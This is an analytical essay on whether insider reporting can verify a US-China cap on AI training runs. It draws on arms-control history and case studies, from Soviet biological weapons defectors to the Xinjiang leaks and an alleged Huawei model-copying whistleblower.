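# Insider Reporting in AI Agreements Between Open and Closed States

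## What insider reporting is and why it may expose open societies more

Insider reporting is the disclosure of a suspected violation by someone who learned of it through their work. Under an international agreement on artificial intelligence (AI), that person might be an engineer at an AI company, a technician in a data centre, or an official who saw the order to commit the violation. Their disclosure is one means of verification, which is how parties to an agreement check whether the others are keeping it. Verification catches some cheats and deters others. *Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, adds that it also lets honest parties show that they are complying. The idea of using insiders for verification is decades older than modern AI, and so is the main complaint against it, that it would expose open societies while revealing very little about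 closed ones.

### A cap on training runs

Suppose the United States and China agree to declare their large training runs to each other and to keep every run under a cap. A training run is the computation that produces an AI model. Thousands of specialised chips process a body of data, often for months, and larger runs have tended to produce more capable models. The state showing that it has kept to the cap is called the Prover, and the state checking is called the Verifier. Under this agreement, each state has both roles.

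Either state could cheat by understating the size of a run, hiding a run in a data centre that the other side knows about, or building a secret data centre. The chips and buildings in a secret data centre are undeclared compute. A false declaration can at least be tested, but hidden activity is harder to rule out. Harack and colleagues observe that although a state can easily show what a given team is doing, it would struggle to show that no other team exists.

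Much of the checking would be technical verification, meaning checks that use chips, sensors, network devices, chip records, imagery or cryptographic proofs. Such checks face the transparency-security tradeoff, in which information that proves compliance can also reveal secrets that a rival could exploit. For example, an inspector who can confirm where all of China's chips are also knows where its military keeps its chips.

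Insiders are another way to detect a hidden run, since it still needs staff. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) reports that developers publicly listed 287 contributors for OpenAI's GPT-4, 529 for Meta's Llama 3 and 1,254 for Google DeepMind's Gemini. These lists leave out the people who build and maintain data centres. Undeclared compute is the kind of cheating that is hardest for the Prover to disprove, but it is also the kind that the most people would have to know something about. They include researchers, the officials who gave the order, construction crews, chip and power suppliers, and staff in finance, procurement and law.

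### Whistleblowers, interviewees and spies

Baker and colleagues use the term personnel-based verification for every method that relies on how hard it is to get a large group to keep a secret. They distinguish three such methods, and the differences matter a good deal when one of the states is closed.

A whistleblower reveals a violation deliberately. A formal programme would give employees a protected way to do so, and perhaps a reward, within limits that both states had agreed in advance. Interviews may reveal a violation even if the employee does not intend to. The Verifier questions staff about their work and looks for answers that are inconsistent with each other or with the declarations, on the theory that colluding employees may not lie well. A recruited intelligence source works secretly for the other state, and intelligence agencies can supplement the source's information with intercepted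 messages and computer break-ins.

Whistleblower programmes and interviews depend on the Prover's cooperation. An agency could collect tips without it, but regular private meetings between employees and the Verifier need the host government's consent, and a government that formally consents still controls who attends. Spying doesn't need consent, but its findings can be hard to use. Harack and colleagues describe a disclosure dilemma, in which a state that learns of a violation from a spy may keep quiet because the accusation would expose the spy. For example, the United States could know that China had broken the cap but be unable to reveal its source.

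### Inspection by the people

The proposal to make insider reporting part of a treaty dates from the late 1950s, when negotiators were arguing about nuclear weapons and missiles. *Inspection for Disarmament* (Melman, 1958) reported on a Columbia University study of whether inspectors could police a ban on arms production. Its technical contributors found that aircraft could not spot a well-concealed missile already in place, and that nobody had a good way to confirm how many weapons a country had made in the past. Melman proposed to fill these gaps with what he called "inspection by the people".

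He estimated that 200 to 400 large missiles could devastate any of the world's larger land areas, and that each would take about 400,000 hours of work, including work on materials and components. At 2,000 hours per worker per year, that is 40,000 to 80,000 years of labour. He argued that with so many people involved, a single defector would reveal the whole effort. He therefore proposed that the treaty make it every citizen's duty to report violations to an international inspectorate, which would protect those who came forward and help them leave the country if necessary.

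The argument applies to AI, but less strongly. A frontier model has hundreds or low thousands of named contributors, whereas Melman was counting on tens of thousands of workers, so there are fewer potential defectors. Melman himself saw that the number of workers could be misleading, because people in much of American industry routinely made parts without knowing what they were for. He also had the examples of Weimar Germany and Palestine, where secret arms production had survived because much of the population sympathised with it.

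In March 1958, William Evan, a sociologist who wrote a chapter of Melman's book, surveyed the public in six countries through the Gallup organisation's American institute and its affiliates, and in Japan through the newspaper Yomiuri. Interviewers asked people whether they favoured a worldwide inspection body, whether they favoured making it each person's duty to report secret weapons-making, and whether they would report it themselves.

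| Country | People interviewed | Favour inspection | Favour a duty to report | Would report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1,610 | 70% | 73% | 80% |
| Great Britain | 1,000 | 72% | 54% | 50% |
| France | 287 | 85% | 74% | 63% |
| West Germany | 282 | 92% | 86% | 73% |
| India | 250 | 78% | 71% | 63% |
| Japan | 200 | 91% | 80% | 83% |

Evan had expected support to fall as the questions became more personal. It did in most of the countries, but it rose in the United States. He attributed this to respect for the law, based on comments that people volunteered. Many Americans distrusted the Russians too much to want the inspection body, but said they would obey a law that required reporting. Scientists and engineers, the people most likely to recognise a violation, were more willing to report than everyone else (84% compared with 69%), but the survey included only 51 of them across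 all six countries.

Evan conceded that these numbers are a weak guide to what people will do, because the question was novel and hypothetical. *Arms Control Procedure* (Portnoy 1971), a law-journal reassessment of insider reporting, also identifies a flaw in the question's wording. It asked what people would do if they knew that "someone" in their country was secretly making forbidden weapons, and it is unclear how many took that to include their own government. An AI agreement would need people to inform on the state, which is a different act from informing on a rogue manufacturer.

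The larger gap is that Evan polled no closed states. He left out the Soviet Union and its allies because pollsters could not reach their people, and he called the omission especially regrettable. The poll can therefore suggest that insiders in open societies might talk, but it cannot measure how open and closed societies differ on this.

The book that launched the idea of insider reporting already included the asymmetry complaint as a caveat. Melman wrote that a poll means something where people can dissent from their government without fear of serious reprisal, and that the Soviet system met that condition to a limited degree at best. If that continued, inspection there would have to rely almost entirely on the inspectors. He hoped that their presence and their repeated invitations to the public might slowly change the climate.

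Others took up the proposal. *Psychological inspection* (1960), a paper from the American research institute RAND, described a method that would look for evidence of violations in people rather than in places. In the same year, a scientist asked the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev whether he would agree to turn whole populations into an inspection force, and Khrushchev replied that he was ready to sign such a proposal at any time. Portnoy, who quotes the exchange, thought the only sure way to learn how governments would respond was to make them the offer. But Khrushchev may have agreed so readily because a government that expects to keep its citizens quiet gives up little by inviting them to report violations.

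By 1971 politicians and academics had almost completely dropped the subject. Portnoy set out four conditions that such a scheme must meet: enough people are willing to report, they have a safe channel, they can recognize a violation, and the body receiving the reports can tell true ones from false. He took the objection about closed societies seriously on more than one of these conditions. Soviet citizens had reason to fear formal or informal punishment, and Soviet institutions gave even high officials only partial information, so a worker might help break a treaty without knowing it. But he cited earlier writers who thought an autocratic system might produce more informers than a free one, because it gave people more reason to turn on it. He also argued that visible suppression of informants would itself be evidence of a breach.

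Portnoy's own proposal shows the asymmetry more clearly than his replies to critics. It concerned missiles that carry several separately aimed warheads, which satellites cannot count. He wanted citizen reports as an extra check on both sides, but a different main check for each. The main assurance of Soviet compliance would be a ban on test flights, which each state could monitor from outside, while the main assurance of American compliance would be the openness of American society. Although Portnoy was sympathetic to citizen reporting, he built the asymmetry into his design and accepted it, provided there was also a way to monitor the closed side that did not rely on people.

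The physicist Joseph Rotblat revived the idea after the Cold War under the name "societal verification". *Societal Verification* (Rotblat, 1993) considers a world without nuclear weapons, where a state that hid even a few could blackmail the rest. Rotblat thought that a 90 to 95 per cent chance of detection was generally acceptable for other weapons, but that a complete nuclear ban needed an error close to zero. Instruments alone would not achieve that, in his view, so citizens would also have to report violations. He separated reports by the general public from whistleblowing by scientists and technologists, who could also watch their own profession for signs such as a colleague who changes jobs and stops publishing.

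Rotblat pointed out that all six countries in the 1958 poll were democracies, and reported the general view that citizen reporting would probably fail elsewhere. He disputed that view, using Iraq under Saddam Hussein as his example. If nearly every state had joined the ban, Iraq could refuse, which would reveal its intentions and bring sanctions, or it could join and accept monitoring offices on its soil, where a few genuine reports would be enough to start an investigation. This reasoning holds for a weak state facing a united world. It is much weaker for an agreement between the United States and China, because it is hard to see who would force that choice on either of them. Even Rotblat expected that inspectors would have to be far more vigilant in non-democratic countries.

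Interest has been intermittent since then. Bansak (2012) reported remarks by Rose Gottemoeller, then the acting US under secretary of state for arms control, who imagined citizens helping to detect treaty violations with sensors in their mobile phones. A phone can register a physical trace of a weapon, but to detect a training run that breaks a cap inside an ordinary-looking data centre, the Verifier still needs someone who works there.

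### The asymmetry argument

The complaint that recurs in this history has five steps. Here, an open state is one where the press, courts and legislature can make an insider's disclosure public, and a closed state is one where the government can usually suppress it.

1. *Detection depends on insiders.* If instruments could catch nearly every violation unaided, it would matter little who talks. This premise therefore stands or falls with what technical verification can cover.
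2. *Closed states suppress their insiders.* The test is how insiders in such states have behaved, which the next section examines. A further test is whether a well-designed reporting channel could change their behaviour.
3. *Open states cannot suppress theirs, or will not.* An estimate of what the United States would really expose tests this, and it has to include secret government work as well as talkative companies.
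4. *So the agreement binds the open state more.* How much more depends on the reporting asymmetry, the difference between two states in the chance that an insider reveals a violation of equal size. That calls for a calculation covering every method of detection together.
5. *So the open state should refuse the agreement, or demand other checks.* This is a political judgement, and the place to test it is the question of whether the United States would accept what the calculation shows.

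Step 4 uses the words "of equal size" because the number of potential witnesses depends on the size of the violation. Portnoy noted that if a treaty left each side with more than a thousand missiles, it would take thousands of people to tip the balance, while a handful could evade a total ban by assembling a few bombs. A Chinese run far above the cap and an American run slightly above it would likewise involve different numbers of potential witnesses, so comparing them would show little about the two political systems.

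Step 4 also combines two grievances that need different answers. The first is that China could cheat undetected because the miss rate, the probability that a method fails to detect a violation that is taking place, would be too high there. The second is that everyone would see what the United States was doing. If the United States intends to keep to the cap, this visibility is mostly an advantage, since it reassures China without requiring inspectors. It becomes a burden if Washington wants the option of cheating, if disclosures reveal secrets unrelated to the cap, or if mistaken reports cause repeated false alarms. The miss rate for China is the more serious grievance, and making the United States less visible would not lower it.

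A gap also does not directly imply that the United States should refuse an agreement. American employees already talk to reporters without an agreement in force, and Chinese employees would not talk more if the United States refused one. Under an agreement, however, a leak about a large training run would become evidence of a broken promise. Whether that risk is worth accepting depends on what the United States gets in return, and therefore on the "other checks" in step 5.

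### What current researchers conclude

Recent work on AI verification accepts only parts of this argument. Harack and colleagues think that interviews and protected whistleblowing can be useful when the stakes are low but have severe limitations when the stakes are high, because a determined Prover can keep the Verifier away from anyone who has witnessed a violation, or staff the forbidden project with loyal people from the start. For agreements that regulate activity inside data centres, they favour hardware-based verification instead, and judge that a robust form of it could be ready within a few years if states made a serious effort.

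A cap on frontier training between rival powers is about as high-stakes as an AI agreement gets, so on this view it should not rely on insiders. But this reasoning depends on the stakes rather than the type of government, since Washington can also pick loyal people, clear them for secret work and keep them apart from everyone else. It therefore supports the claim that closed states can silence their insiders but weakens the claim that open states cannot.

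Baker and colleagues give insiders a larger role, making whistleblower programmes one of six largely independent layers of verification, three of them technical and three that work through people. They argue that any layer, if fully implemented, could verify compliance on its own. But they rate the effectiveness of whistleblower programmes as unclear, because it depends on how many accomplices a violation needs and how loyal they are. They also acknowledge that a major effort to ensure secrecy and loyalty might defeat both the protections and the rewards for whistleblowers.

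Baker and colleagues keep the layer anyway, for two reasons. The first is that a whistleblower programme needs no new technology and could start at short notice, whereas they expect states to be able to get round the chip-based and sensor-based layers until research has made substantial progress. An agreement signed soon would therefore depend more on people than one signed later, and the asymmetry would be worst in the early years. The second reason is that insiders make the technical layers harder to defeat, because a state needs engineers to fool a sensor or plant a flaw in a chip, and any of them might talk.

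That protection may weaken as AI systems take over more of the engineering. A violation will then need fewer people, so Baker and colleagues expect personnel-based methods to become somewhat less effective. They think managers, the people who build and maintain data centres, and those who oversee deployed systems may still be involved. In a closed state, that group would be small enough for the government to choose its members carefully.

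## Estimating whether insiders in a closed state will report

The second step of the asymmetry argument is that closed states suppress their insiders. Some insiders talk anyway, though people often make the argument as if none do. Soviet, Russian, Iraqi and Chinese insiders have all revealed things that their governments badly wanted to hide. For an AI agreement, the important questions are how long they took to talk, which secrets they revealed, and whether any of those secrets resembled a hidden training run.

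### The Soviet biological weapons programme

The nearest historical match is the Soviet biological weapons programme. A treaty banned the work, tens of thousands of people took part, and much of it went on in institutes that looked civilian. According to *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* (Leitenberg, 2014), Moscow decided at the end of 1971 to expand the programme, a few months before signing the Biological Weapons Convention. The convention took effect in March 1975 without on-site verification, which American and Soviet negotiators had removed from the British draft.

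Much of the new work went to Biopreparat, an organisation that the Soviet leadership created in 1973 and 1974 under the cover of civil biotechnology. *Nuclear Blindness* (Davis, 1999) counts 52 Biopreparat sites with at least 50,000 employees, plus perhaps 15,000 more people at the Ministry of Defence's own sites. Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's first deputy director until 1992, told the US Congress that he had about 32,000 employees and 40 facilities under his authority, and that the whole programme had more than 60,000 people (*Testimony of Dr. Kenneth Alibek*, 1999). The two accounts roughly agree on the total but differ on Biopreparat's share.

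*The Anti-Plague System and the Soviet Biological Warfare Program* (Zilinskas 2006) reports that most of the program's scientists, engineers and technicians did not know its ultimate purpose. Every secret activity had a "legend", a cover story that made it sound peaceful or defensive. Work on a dangerous virus, for example, was described as vaccine research. If so, at most about 30,000 people knew the purpose, and the real number may be much lower. The Federation of American Scientists, a research group, puts the number of Biopreparat's experts on deadly pathogens at 1,000 to 2,000. Even that is about as many people as Google DeepMind listed as contributors to Gemini. Yet the first known defector came more than 14 years after the convention took effect.

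Fear of the KGB, the Soviet security service, explains only part of this silence. The former weapons scientists interviewed for Zilinskas (2016), *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia*, had all been told at KGB briefings that the United States was secretly doing the same work. Some found the briefings crude, but others may well have believed them. Someone who thinks the other side is cheating, or has never heard of the treaty, sees no violation to report. Privilege also helped keep insiders silent. In Alibek and Handelman's *Biohazard* (1999), Alibek recalls earning as much as a government minister, and says that for a long time he saw no conflict between his work and his oath as a doctor.

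Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, was the first to report. In October 1989, while visiting France, he walked into the British embassy in Paris and asked for asylum. British intelligence checked his identity and flew him to England within hours. He lived in Britain until he died in 2001.

Western governments already had suspicions, partly because of an anthrax outbreak in Sverdlovsk in 1979. The US Defense Intelligence Agency's 1986 report, *Soviet Biological Warfare Threat*, described an offensive programme in some detail. Christopher Davis, who wrote *Nuclear Blindness*, was then on the British Defence Intelligence Staff and helped debrief Pasechnik. He says in the Frontline interview *Dr. Christopher Davis* that by the mid-to-late 1980s he and his colleagues were sure a large secret programme existed, but they could not prove it and academics were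 sceptical. They had "quite a lot of the bones" but few of the details. Pasechnik revealed the programme's scale, which the Federation of American Scientists puts at ten times the American and British estimates. He also revealed that part of it was strategic, meaning it was designed to spread plague and smallpox among whole populations.

Pasechnik's report did not stop the work. Britain and the United States protested to Moscow in the spring of 1990, and Leitenberg counts as many as fifteen more times by July 1991 that Western leaders and officials pressed the Soviet government to close the programme. The Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, knew about the programme and denied it. When a British and American team visited four sites in January 1991, their hosts had cleaned up and rehearsed their stories. Davis asked about heavy dents in the steel door of a chamber he believed had been used for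 explosive tests, and was told that workmen had hammered the door to make it fit. The programme ran until at least March 1992. Pasechnik gave his first interview, to The Spectator (1993) and the BBC, more than three years after he defected.

Alibek left for the United States with his family in 1992, after seventeen years inside Biopreparat. He could describe the system from near the top, while Pasechnik had known it mainly from one institute. With two independent senior witnesses, Western governments could challenge the new Russian leadership more confidently. But it remained disputed whether the Soviet Union had put biological weapons on long-range missiles. Alibek describes a 1988 meeting about loading anthrax onto SS-18 intercontinental missiles, and Davis wrote that missiles with plague warheads were available before 1985. Leitenberg, who co-wrote a long history of the programme, found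 no evidence that the Soviet Union had a biological warhead for such a missile. Testimony from two honest insiders can therefore establish that a programme exists without settling whether it has the most alarming weapons attributed to it.

No one from the military half of the programme came forward as Pasechnik did. Zilinskas writes that the officers and officials who ran it have said nothing in public except to deny that it existed or that it was offensive. What outsiders know about it comes from the civilian half, including remarks that military scientists let slip to civilian colleagues. Three Ministry of Defence laboratories were still closed to foreigners when Leitenberg testified in 2014. Within the same state, over the same years, information leaked from the half that employed civilians and sent some of them abroad, while the military half stayed closed. A government planning a forbidden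 training run could choose to organise it like the military half.

Both defections also came after the Soviet state had begun to weaken. Pasechnik left during Gorbachev's reforms, and Alibek left after the state had collapsed. Insiders would probably have stayed silent longer under a government that remained firmly in control, but the programme's history gives little basis for estimating how much longer.

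### Russian nerve agents

Vil Mirzayanov spoke publicly, in his own country, and under a government that was no longer really closed. He was a chemist at a secret Moscow institute that helped develop Novichok, a family of nerve agents. Vladimir Uglev, one of the designers, later described fifteen years of work on hundreds of compounds. The program's total staff is harder to establish than Biopreparat's, but more than a thousand scientists worked at one military laboratory in the closed town of Shikhany. Mirzayanov made his first disclosure about two years after a 1989 agreement between Gorbachev and President George H. W. Bush on destroying chemical weapons.

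His wife told the Los Angeles Times (1992) that he had tried to warn the outside world in a Moscow tabloid in 1991 and that the West did not react. His superiors did, and when the institute cut staff the following February, he was among the first to lose his job, after 27 years. In September 1992 he and the environmental activist Lev Fedorov published another warning in the weekly *Moscow News*, and he then gave interviews to a Russian newspaper and the *Baltimore Sun*.

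This time the state reacted quickly. The Security Ministry, which had taken over the KGB's internal work, arrested Mirzayanov on 22 October and held him in Lefortovo prison for about twelve days. The law did not clearly cover what he had done. According to Waller's *Post-Soviet Sakharovs*, written while the case was pending, the prime minister signed a secret decree in March 1993 that made the disclosure a crime retroactively. Mirzayanov refused to attend his closed-door trial, and in the Los Angeles Times (1994) he called it a Stalinist farce. The prosecution failed after an international outcry. Times Higher Education reported that the authorities then sued him for 30 million roubles. By 2018 he was living in the United States.

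He did more than confirm what was already known. The Christian Science Monitor's *Trial of Scientist Raises Doubts About Russian Freedoms* records his warning that Russia could make such weapons from agricultural pesticides, outside the usual factories, and so keep them off inspectors' lists. For an AI agreement, the equivalent would be an engineer who explains that a run is using chips or methods that the declaration forms don't cover.

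It is less clear whether he was reporting a violation. According to The Independent, the research broke pledges by Gorbachev and by Boris Yeltsin, Russia's first president, but no international agreement. Waller thought Russia was breaching the 1989 accord, which required each side to list the chemical weapon compounds it was developing. The state prosecuted him for revealing secrets, regardless of whether what he revealed was lawful.

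Once he had spoken, others followed. A leak during a Novichok test had poisoned Andrei Zheleznyakov in 1987, and he had kept quiet for five years because his pension depended on it. He went public in late 1992 and died the next July. Uglev published an article in early 1993, relying on his immunity as a local councillor, and lost his job. Vladimir Petrenko, a former officer and fellow councillor, spoke about experiments from the early 1980s that he believed had ruined his health. The leaders of his old laboratory asked its scientists to vote for lifting his immunity, then announced that everyone had voted against him. His supporters said that 800 of the 1,100 voters had backed him. If they were right, most of the scientists who voted sympathised with a whistleblower but had never spoken out themselves.

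The case supports fairly well Portnoy's point that visible suppression is evidence of a breach. The military accused Petrenko of both fabricating his claims and betraying secrets, which cannot both be true. Decades later, Russian officials still denied that Novichok existed, although the state had prosecuted Mirzayanov for disclosing it, as the investigative outlet Proekt points out. But the argument only works if the prosecution is public. Mirzayanov had newspapers willing to print him, legislators who helped get him out of prison and foreign reporters who followed the case. The Soviet Union of 1980 could have made him disappear from public view, and China today could probably do the same.

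### A real defector and a false one in Iraq

Iraq's biological weapons programme dated from at least 1974, and the United Nations ordered Iraq to give it up in 1991. Davis measures the programme by its output of about 380,000 litres of botulinum toxin and 84,250 litres of anthrax spores. By its own account, Iraq also had 25 missile warheads ready by the end of 1990. Hussein Kamel, the senior insider who exposed the programme, had run the country's military industries and was a son-in-law of its ruler, Saddam Hussein. He fled to Jordan in August 1995, at least 21 years after the programme began and four years after the UN's order.

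UN inspectors were already in Iraq, questioning its scientists and tracing its imports. They had found purchases of bacterial growth medium far beyond any medical need, and in July 1995 Iraq admitted making biological agents but denied putting them into weapons. Within days of Kamel's defection, it admitted that too and led inspectors to a chicken farm full of documents, which it said Kamel had hidden. The government did not know how much Kamel would reveal, so it had a reason to confess first. Insiders can thus prompt a confession regardless of the quality of their information. But this worked in Iraq because inspectors were already there and sanctions gave the government a reason to look cooperative. Moscow lied in 1990, when it faced no comparable pressure.

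Kamel returned to Iraq in February 1996 on a promise of pardon, and members of his clan killed him within days. He was married to the ruler's daughter and had been able to drive across the border with her. Few people in any weapons programme are in that position, so a whistleblower scheme could not count on finding another witness like him.

Iraq also provides an example of the opposite error. Rafid Ahmed Alwan al-Janabi, an Iraqi engineer code-named "Curveball" by Western intelligence, sought asylum in Germany in 1999 and said Iraq had germ-weapons laboratories mounted on trucks. The US Defense Intelligence Agency circulated almost a hundred reports based on his claims, though American officials had almost no direct access to him. Colin Powell, the US secretary of state, cited the laboratories at the UN Security Council in February 2003 as part of the case for war. Investigators found none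 after the invasion, and a US presidential commission concluded in 2005 that Curveball was a fabricator. He admitted in 2011 that he had lied to help bring down Saddam.

Curveball seemed similar to Pasechnik. Both were émigrés with technical training who described a programme that analysts already believed existed. But specialists checked Pasechnik's account by questioning him for months and then seeing some of the sites, whereas Washington received Curveball's story second-hand. Trusting a false account is more likely when the state is closed, because so few people get out that analysts rely heavily on each one, and a refugee who needs asylum has reasons to say what his hosts want to hear.

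Governments can also fake such reports. Leitenberg writes that after President Nixon ended the American biological weapons programme in November 1969, the FBI and the US Army used a double agent to tell Moscow that the programme was secretly continuing. The operation stopped in 1971. Leitenberg concluded from interviews with former Soviet officials that it had not influenced the Soviet decision to expand their own programme, but it shows that an open state has faked an insider report about whether it was keeping its own promise. Under an AI agreement, either side might plant a false report to provoke a pointless inspection or to discredit genuine witnesses in advance.

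### What has leaked from China

China is the closed state that matters most for an AI agreement, and its secrets do leak. From 2017 it expanded a network of camps in Xinjiang that held perhaps a million people, mostly Uyghurs, and needed a very large staff of guards, teachers and officials. An instructor from one camp testified about it in a Kazakh court in July 2018. In November 2019 *The New York Times* published 403 pages of internal papers, which it said came from a member of the Chinese political establishment who wanted to stop the leaders from escaping blame. A second set of documents, on how to run the camps, reached the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists in the same month.

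By then outsiders already knew from satellite images, construction tenders and former detainees that the camps existed. The documents added evidence of intent and of who gave the orders, including speeches by Xi Jinping and instructions on what to tell students who came home to find their parents gone. The source of the *Times* papers has stayed anonymous, so that person's fate is unknown. A Uyghur woman in the Netherlands said she had helped pass on the second set and had received threats.

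The Xinjiang camps were hard to hide because they had walls and watchtowers, and hundreds of thousands of families were missing someone. A training run doesn't take people from their families, and a data centre looks much the same from above whatever it is computing. Harack and colleagues judge that states cannot reliably learn the details of each other's computing by their own efforts. The Xinjiang papers show that a Chinese official may take an enormous risk over a moral outrage, but few engineers would probably feel the same about a model that is bigger than a treaty allows.

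Some Chinese insiders do report to foreign governments in secret, but they risk prison or death. In 2017 *The New York Times* reported that China had killed or imprisoned 18 to 20 sources of the US Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) between 2010 and 2012. One was reportedly shot in front of colleagues in the courtyard of a government building. Former officials have blamed a traitor within the CIA, a breach of its covert communications, or both. The losses imply that at least 18 people with useful access had been willing to talk, which counts against the idea that nobody in a closed state will. But the CIA could not protect them, and anyone approached since then has presumably heard about it.

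The only one of these Chinese cases that concerns AI began in mid-2025, when a group called HonestAGI ran a statistical test comparing Pangu Pro MoE, a model Huawei had just released openly, with a smaller model from its rival Alibaba. The AI Whistleblower Initiative's *INSIDE AI #16* (2025), a newsletter on disclosures by AI staff, says the test found a correlation of 0.927 between the two models' parameters, the numbers a model learns in training, where similar comparisons rarely exceed 0.7. Huawei acknowledged consulting open-source work, as is common practice. Then, in July, an anonymous writer who claimed to work at Huawei posted a long account on the code-sharing site GitHub.

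According to this account, one Huawei team had repeatedly taken trained models from Alibaba and the Chinese company DeepSeek and presented them as its own, and had deliberately trained one of them on dirty data to remove traces of its origin. Another team had trained two large models from scratch on Huawei's Ascend chips, under harder conditions and with worse access to computing power. The writer's identity and fate are unknown and the allegations are unproven, but the post gave model sizes, the type of chip and how managers had divided the computing power, which is much of what a Verifier checking a cap on training would want to know.

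The case is less encouraging given the writer's motive, which was anger that cheats had prospered while honest colleagues struggled. The writer also hoped that Huawei's chips would one day match those of the American company Nvidia. A patriot who reports a dishonest team might well keep quiet about a secret national project, or be proud to join it. The models were also commercial products, and Huawei had published the one that started the dispute, so outsiders could test it. None of these Chinese disclosures concerned a protected state AI project.

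### How closed states keep insiders quiet

The methods have not changed much since Biopreparat, and they reinforce each other. Secrecy laws make disclosure a crime. Zilinskas notes that Russians can still go to prison for revealing details of classified programmes from before 1992, and China widened its espionage law in 2023 and its state secrets law in 2024. Travel limits keep people who know secrets within reach, in China sometimes for years after they leave the job. States can also put pressure on the relatives of those who do get out. Chinese police have detained family members of Uyghur journalists in the United States who reported on the camps. Compartmentalisation limits each worker to a fragment of the project, so fewer people have anything to tell. For Chinese AI staff, the visible change has been in travel. *The Wall Street Journal* reported in early 2025 that the authorities had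 told leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs to avoid visiting the United States, and *The Information* reported soon afterwards that some DeepSeek employees had to hand in their passports. In March 2026 the *Financial Times* reported that China had barred two founders of the AI company Manus from leaving while officials reviewed its sale to Meta. These measures were apparently meant to keep technology and talent in China, but they also make it harder for a potential witness to defect while abroad, as Pasechnik did on a trip to France.

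### Delay, selection and the missing cases

| Secret | Wait before an insider spoke | Route | What happened to the insider |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet biological weapons | 14 years from the treaty taking effect | Asylum at a British embassy | Lived in Britain until his death |
| Russian nerve agents | About 2 years from the 1989 agreement | Moscow newspapers | Lost his job, jailed and tried, later emigrated |
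| Iraqi biological weapons | 4 years from the UN order | Flight to Jordan | Killed after returning |
| Xinjiang camps | About 1 year to a witness, over 2 to the documents | Foreign court, then foreign press | Source of the *Times* papers unidentified |
| Huawei's Pangu models | Within weeks of the release | Anonymous post | Unidentified |

Insiders in large programmes have more often reported late than never, but the delay has varied enormously. Some of the variation comes from technology, since an official can now copy 403 pages or post an essay without meeting anyone, which Pasechnik could not do. The kind of secret seems to matter more. Commercial misconduct and visible abuses came out fastest. The biological weapons programmes, where the state had the most to lose and the fewest people understood the whole effort, took much longer. The people who ran the Soviet military sites, which are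 the best model for a protected AI project, have still given no public account of them.

A delay of years may be as bad as silence for an AI agreement. A large training run takes months, and the resulting model can be in use soon afterwards. If an engineer revealed in 2031 that China broke the cap in 2027, the disclosure might embarrass Beijing, but it would come too late for the United States to respond in time. On this evidence, disclosure within a year is plausible if a Chinese company cheats with hundreds of ordinary employees and then releases the model. If the state puts a few hundred screened people inside a military facility, the chance should be treated as low, because no case here shows an insider exposing a project like that in time to matter. The later calculation of the gap uses the Biopreparat figures to derive a rough annual reporting rate, but Biopreparat had far more staff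 than such a facility would.

Even these estimates probably overstate how often insiders report, because a list of exposed secrets leaves out every secret that nobody exposed. A forbidden programme that a closed state ran for twenty years, then shut down and burned the records of, would not appear in the table, and neither would a hidden one that is running now. There is also some error in the other direction, because intelligence agencies do not announce their successes. The Federation of American Scientists mentions further defectors from Biopreparat whose names have never become public, so insiders may have reported in secret more often than the public record suggests. Only the agencies could say how often, and even their files leave out the programmes that stayed completely hidden.

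## Estimating what the United States would expose

The third step of the asymmetry argument is that open states cannot or will not suppress their insiders. This is plausible for American AI companies, whose employees resign in public and receive close press coverage. It is less plausible for government projects, which an agreement would also cover, because their staff have security clearances and have kept secrets much longer. Not every disclosure would harm the United States, since the harm depends on what is revealed.

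### Violations, secrets and accusations

An insider might reveal a real violation, such as a training run above the cap. The insider might instead reveal a secret that the agreement allows the United States to keep, or make an accusation that is false or that nobody can settle.

Insiders could expose real US violations even if the government means to comply. The government would be promising on behalf of many companies and agencies, and one of them could break the cap without the president knowing. Defenders of insider reporting say that a state that complies has no violations to reveal, but this assumes that a state acts as a single person. An insider who exposed a breach would embarrass the US government, but would also tell it something it needed to know. A government that means to comply should usually want that report, preferably before China sees it.

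The defenders can also argue that openness makes American promises more credible, because the absence of a report reassures a rival more when an insider would probably have reported a violation. Suppose, using invented numbers, that Beijing thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that an American company is secretly over the cap, and a 60 per cent chance that an insider would reveal such a violation within a year. The chance that the company is cheating and goes unreported for a year is 0.2 × 0.4, or 0.08, and the chance that it is honest is 0.8. After a year without a report, Beijing should therefore lower its estimate of cheating to 0.08/0.88, or about 9 per cent. If the chance of an insider revealing a violation were only 5 per cent, a year without a report would lower the estimate only to about 19 per cent.

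The rival also has to believe that a report was likely, and America's free press may not have convinced the Soviet scientists who sat through the KGB's briefings.

The other two kinds of exposure can hurt a state that complies perfectly. For example, an engineer at an American company might see a model perform far better than its declared computing should allow and report a breach. The company could clear itself by explaining its new training method to the inspectors, but China would then learn the method. *How to design AI whistleblower legislation*, a guide from the legal research group LawAI, raises a related worry that public disclosures could help foreign powers copy a dangerous capability.

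False accusations do damage more slowly, by weakening the incentive to comply. *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, 2026) cites legal scholar Yehonatan Givati's argument that if false reports succeed often enough, firms will expect a fine whether or not they obey the law, and will have less reason to obey it. The same would apply to a state that expected accusations regardless of its conduct. Open societies also produce many reports. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates financial markets, received about 24,980 tips in the 2024 fiscal year and paid awards to 47 whistleblowers. The other tips were not all false, but someone had to sort through them. Under an AI agreement, a rival could demand an inspection based on whichever public allegation suited it.

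### Shellfish toxin in a CIA storeroom

In November 1969 and February 1970, President Nixon ordered the United States to destroy its biological weapons and toxins. The CIA had its own supply at Fort Detrick, the Army's biological laboratory in Maryland, under an arrangement dating from 1952. CIA director Colby (1975) told the Senate in *Statement by W. E. Colby Director of Central Intelligence* that only two or three CIA officers at a time had been cleared for the project. The Army destroyed most of the supply, but about 11 grams of shellfish toxin and 8 milligrams of cobra venom ended up in a vaulted CIA storeroom of about 8 by 10 feet.

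They stayed there for five years. In 1973 Colby's predecessor, James Schlesinger, had ordered all CIA employees to report activities outside the agency's charter. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) offers that order as a precedent for leaders who want their officials to take an AI agreement seriously. In this case the order worked slowly. Colby repeated it several times, and an officer not directly involved in the Fort Detrick project finally brought the project up in late April 1975. Searchers found the toxin on 20 May. The CIA notified the White House and the chairmen of its four oversight committees, and in mid-June it told the special Senate committee under Frank Church that was investigating the intelligence agencies. Church opened his public hearings with the case on 16 September.

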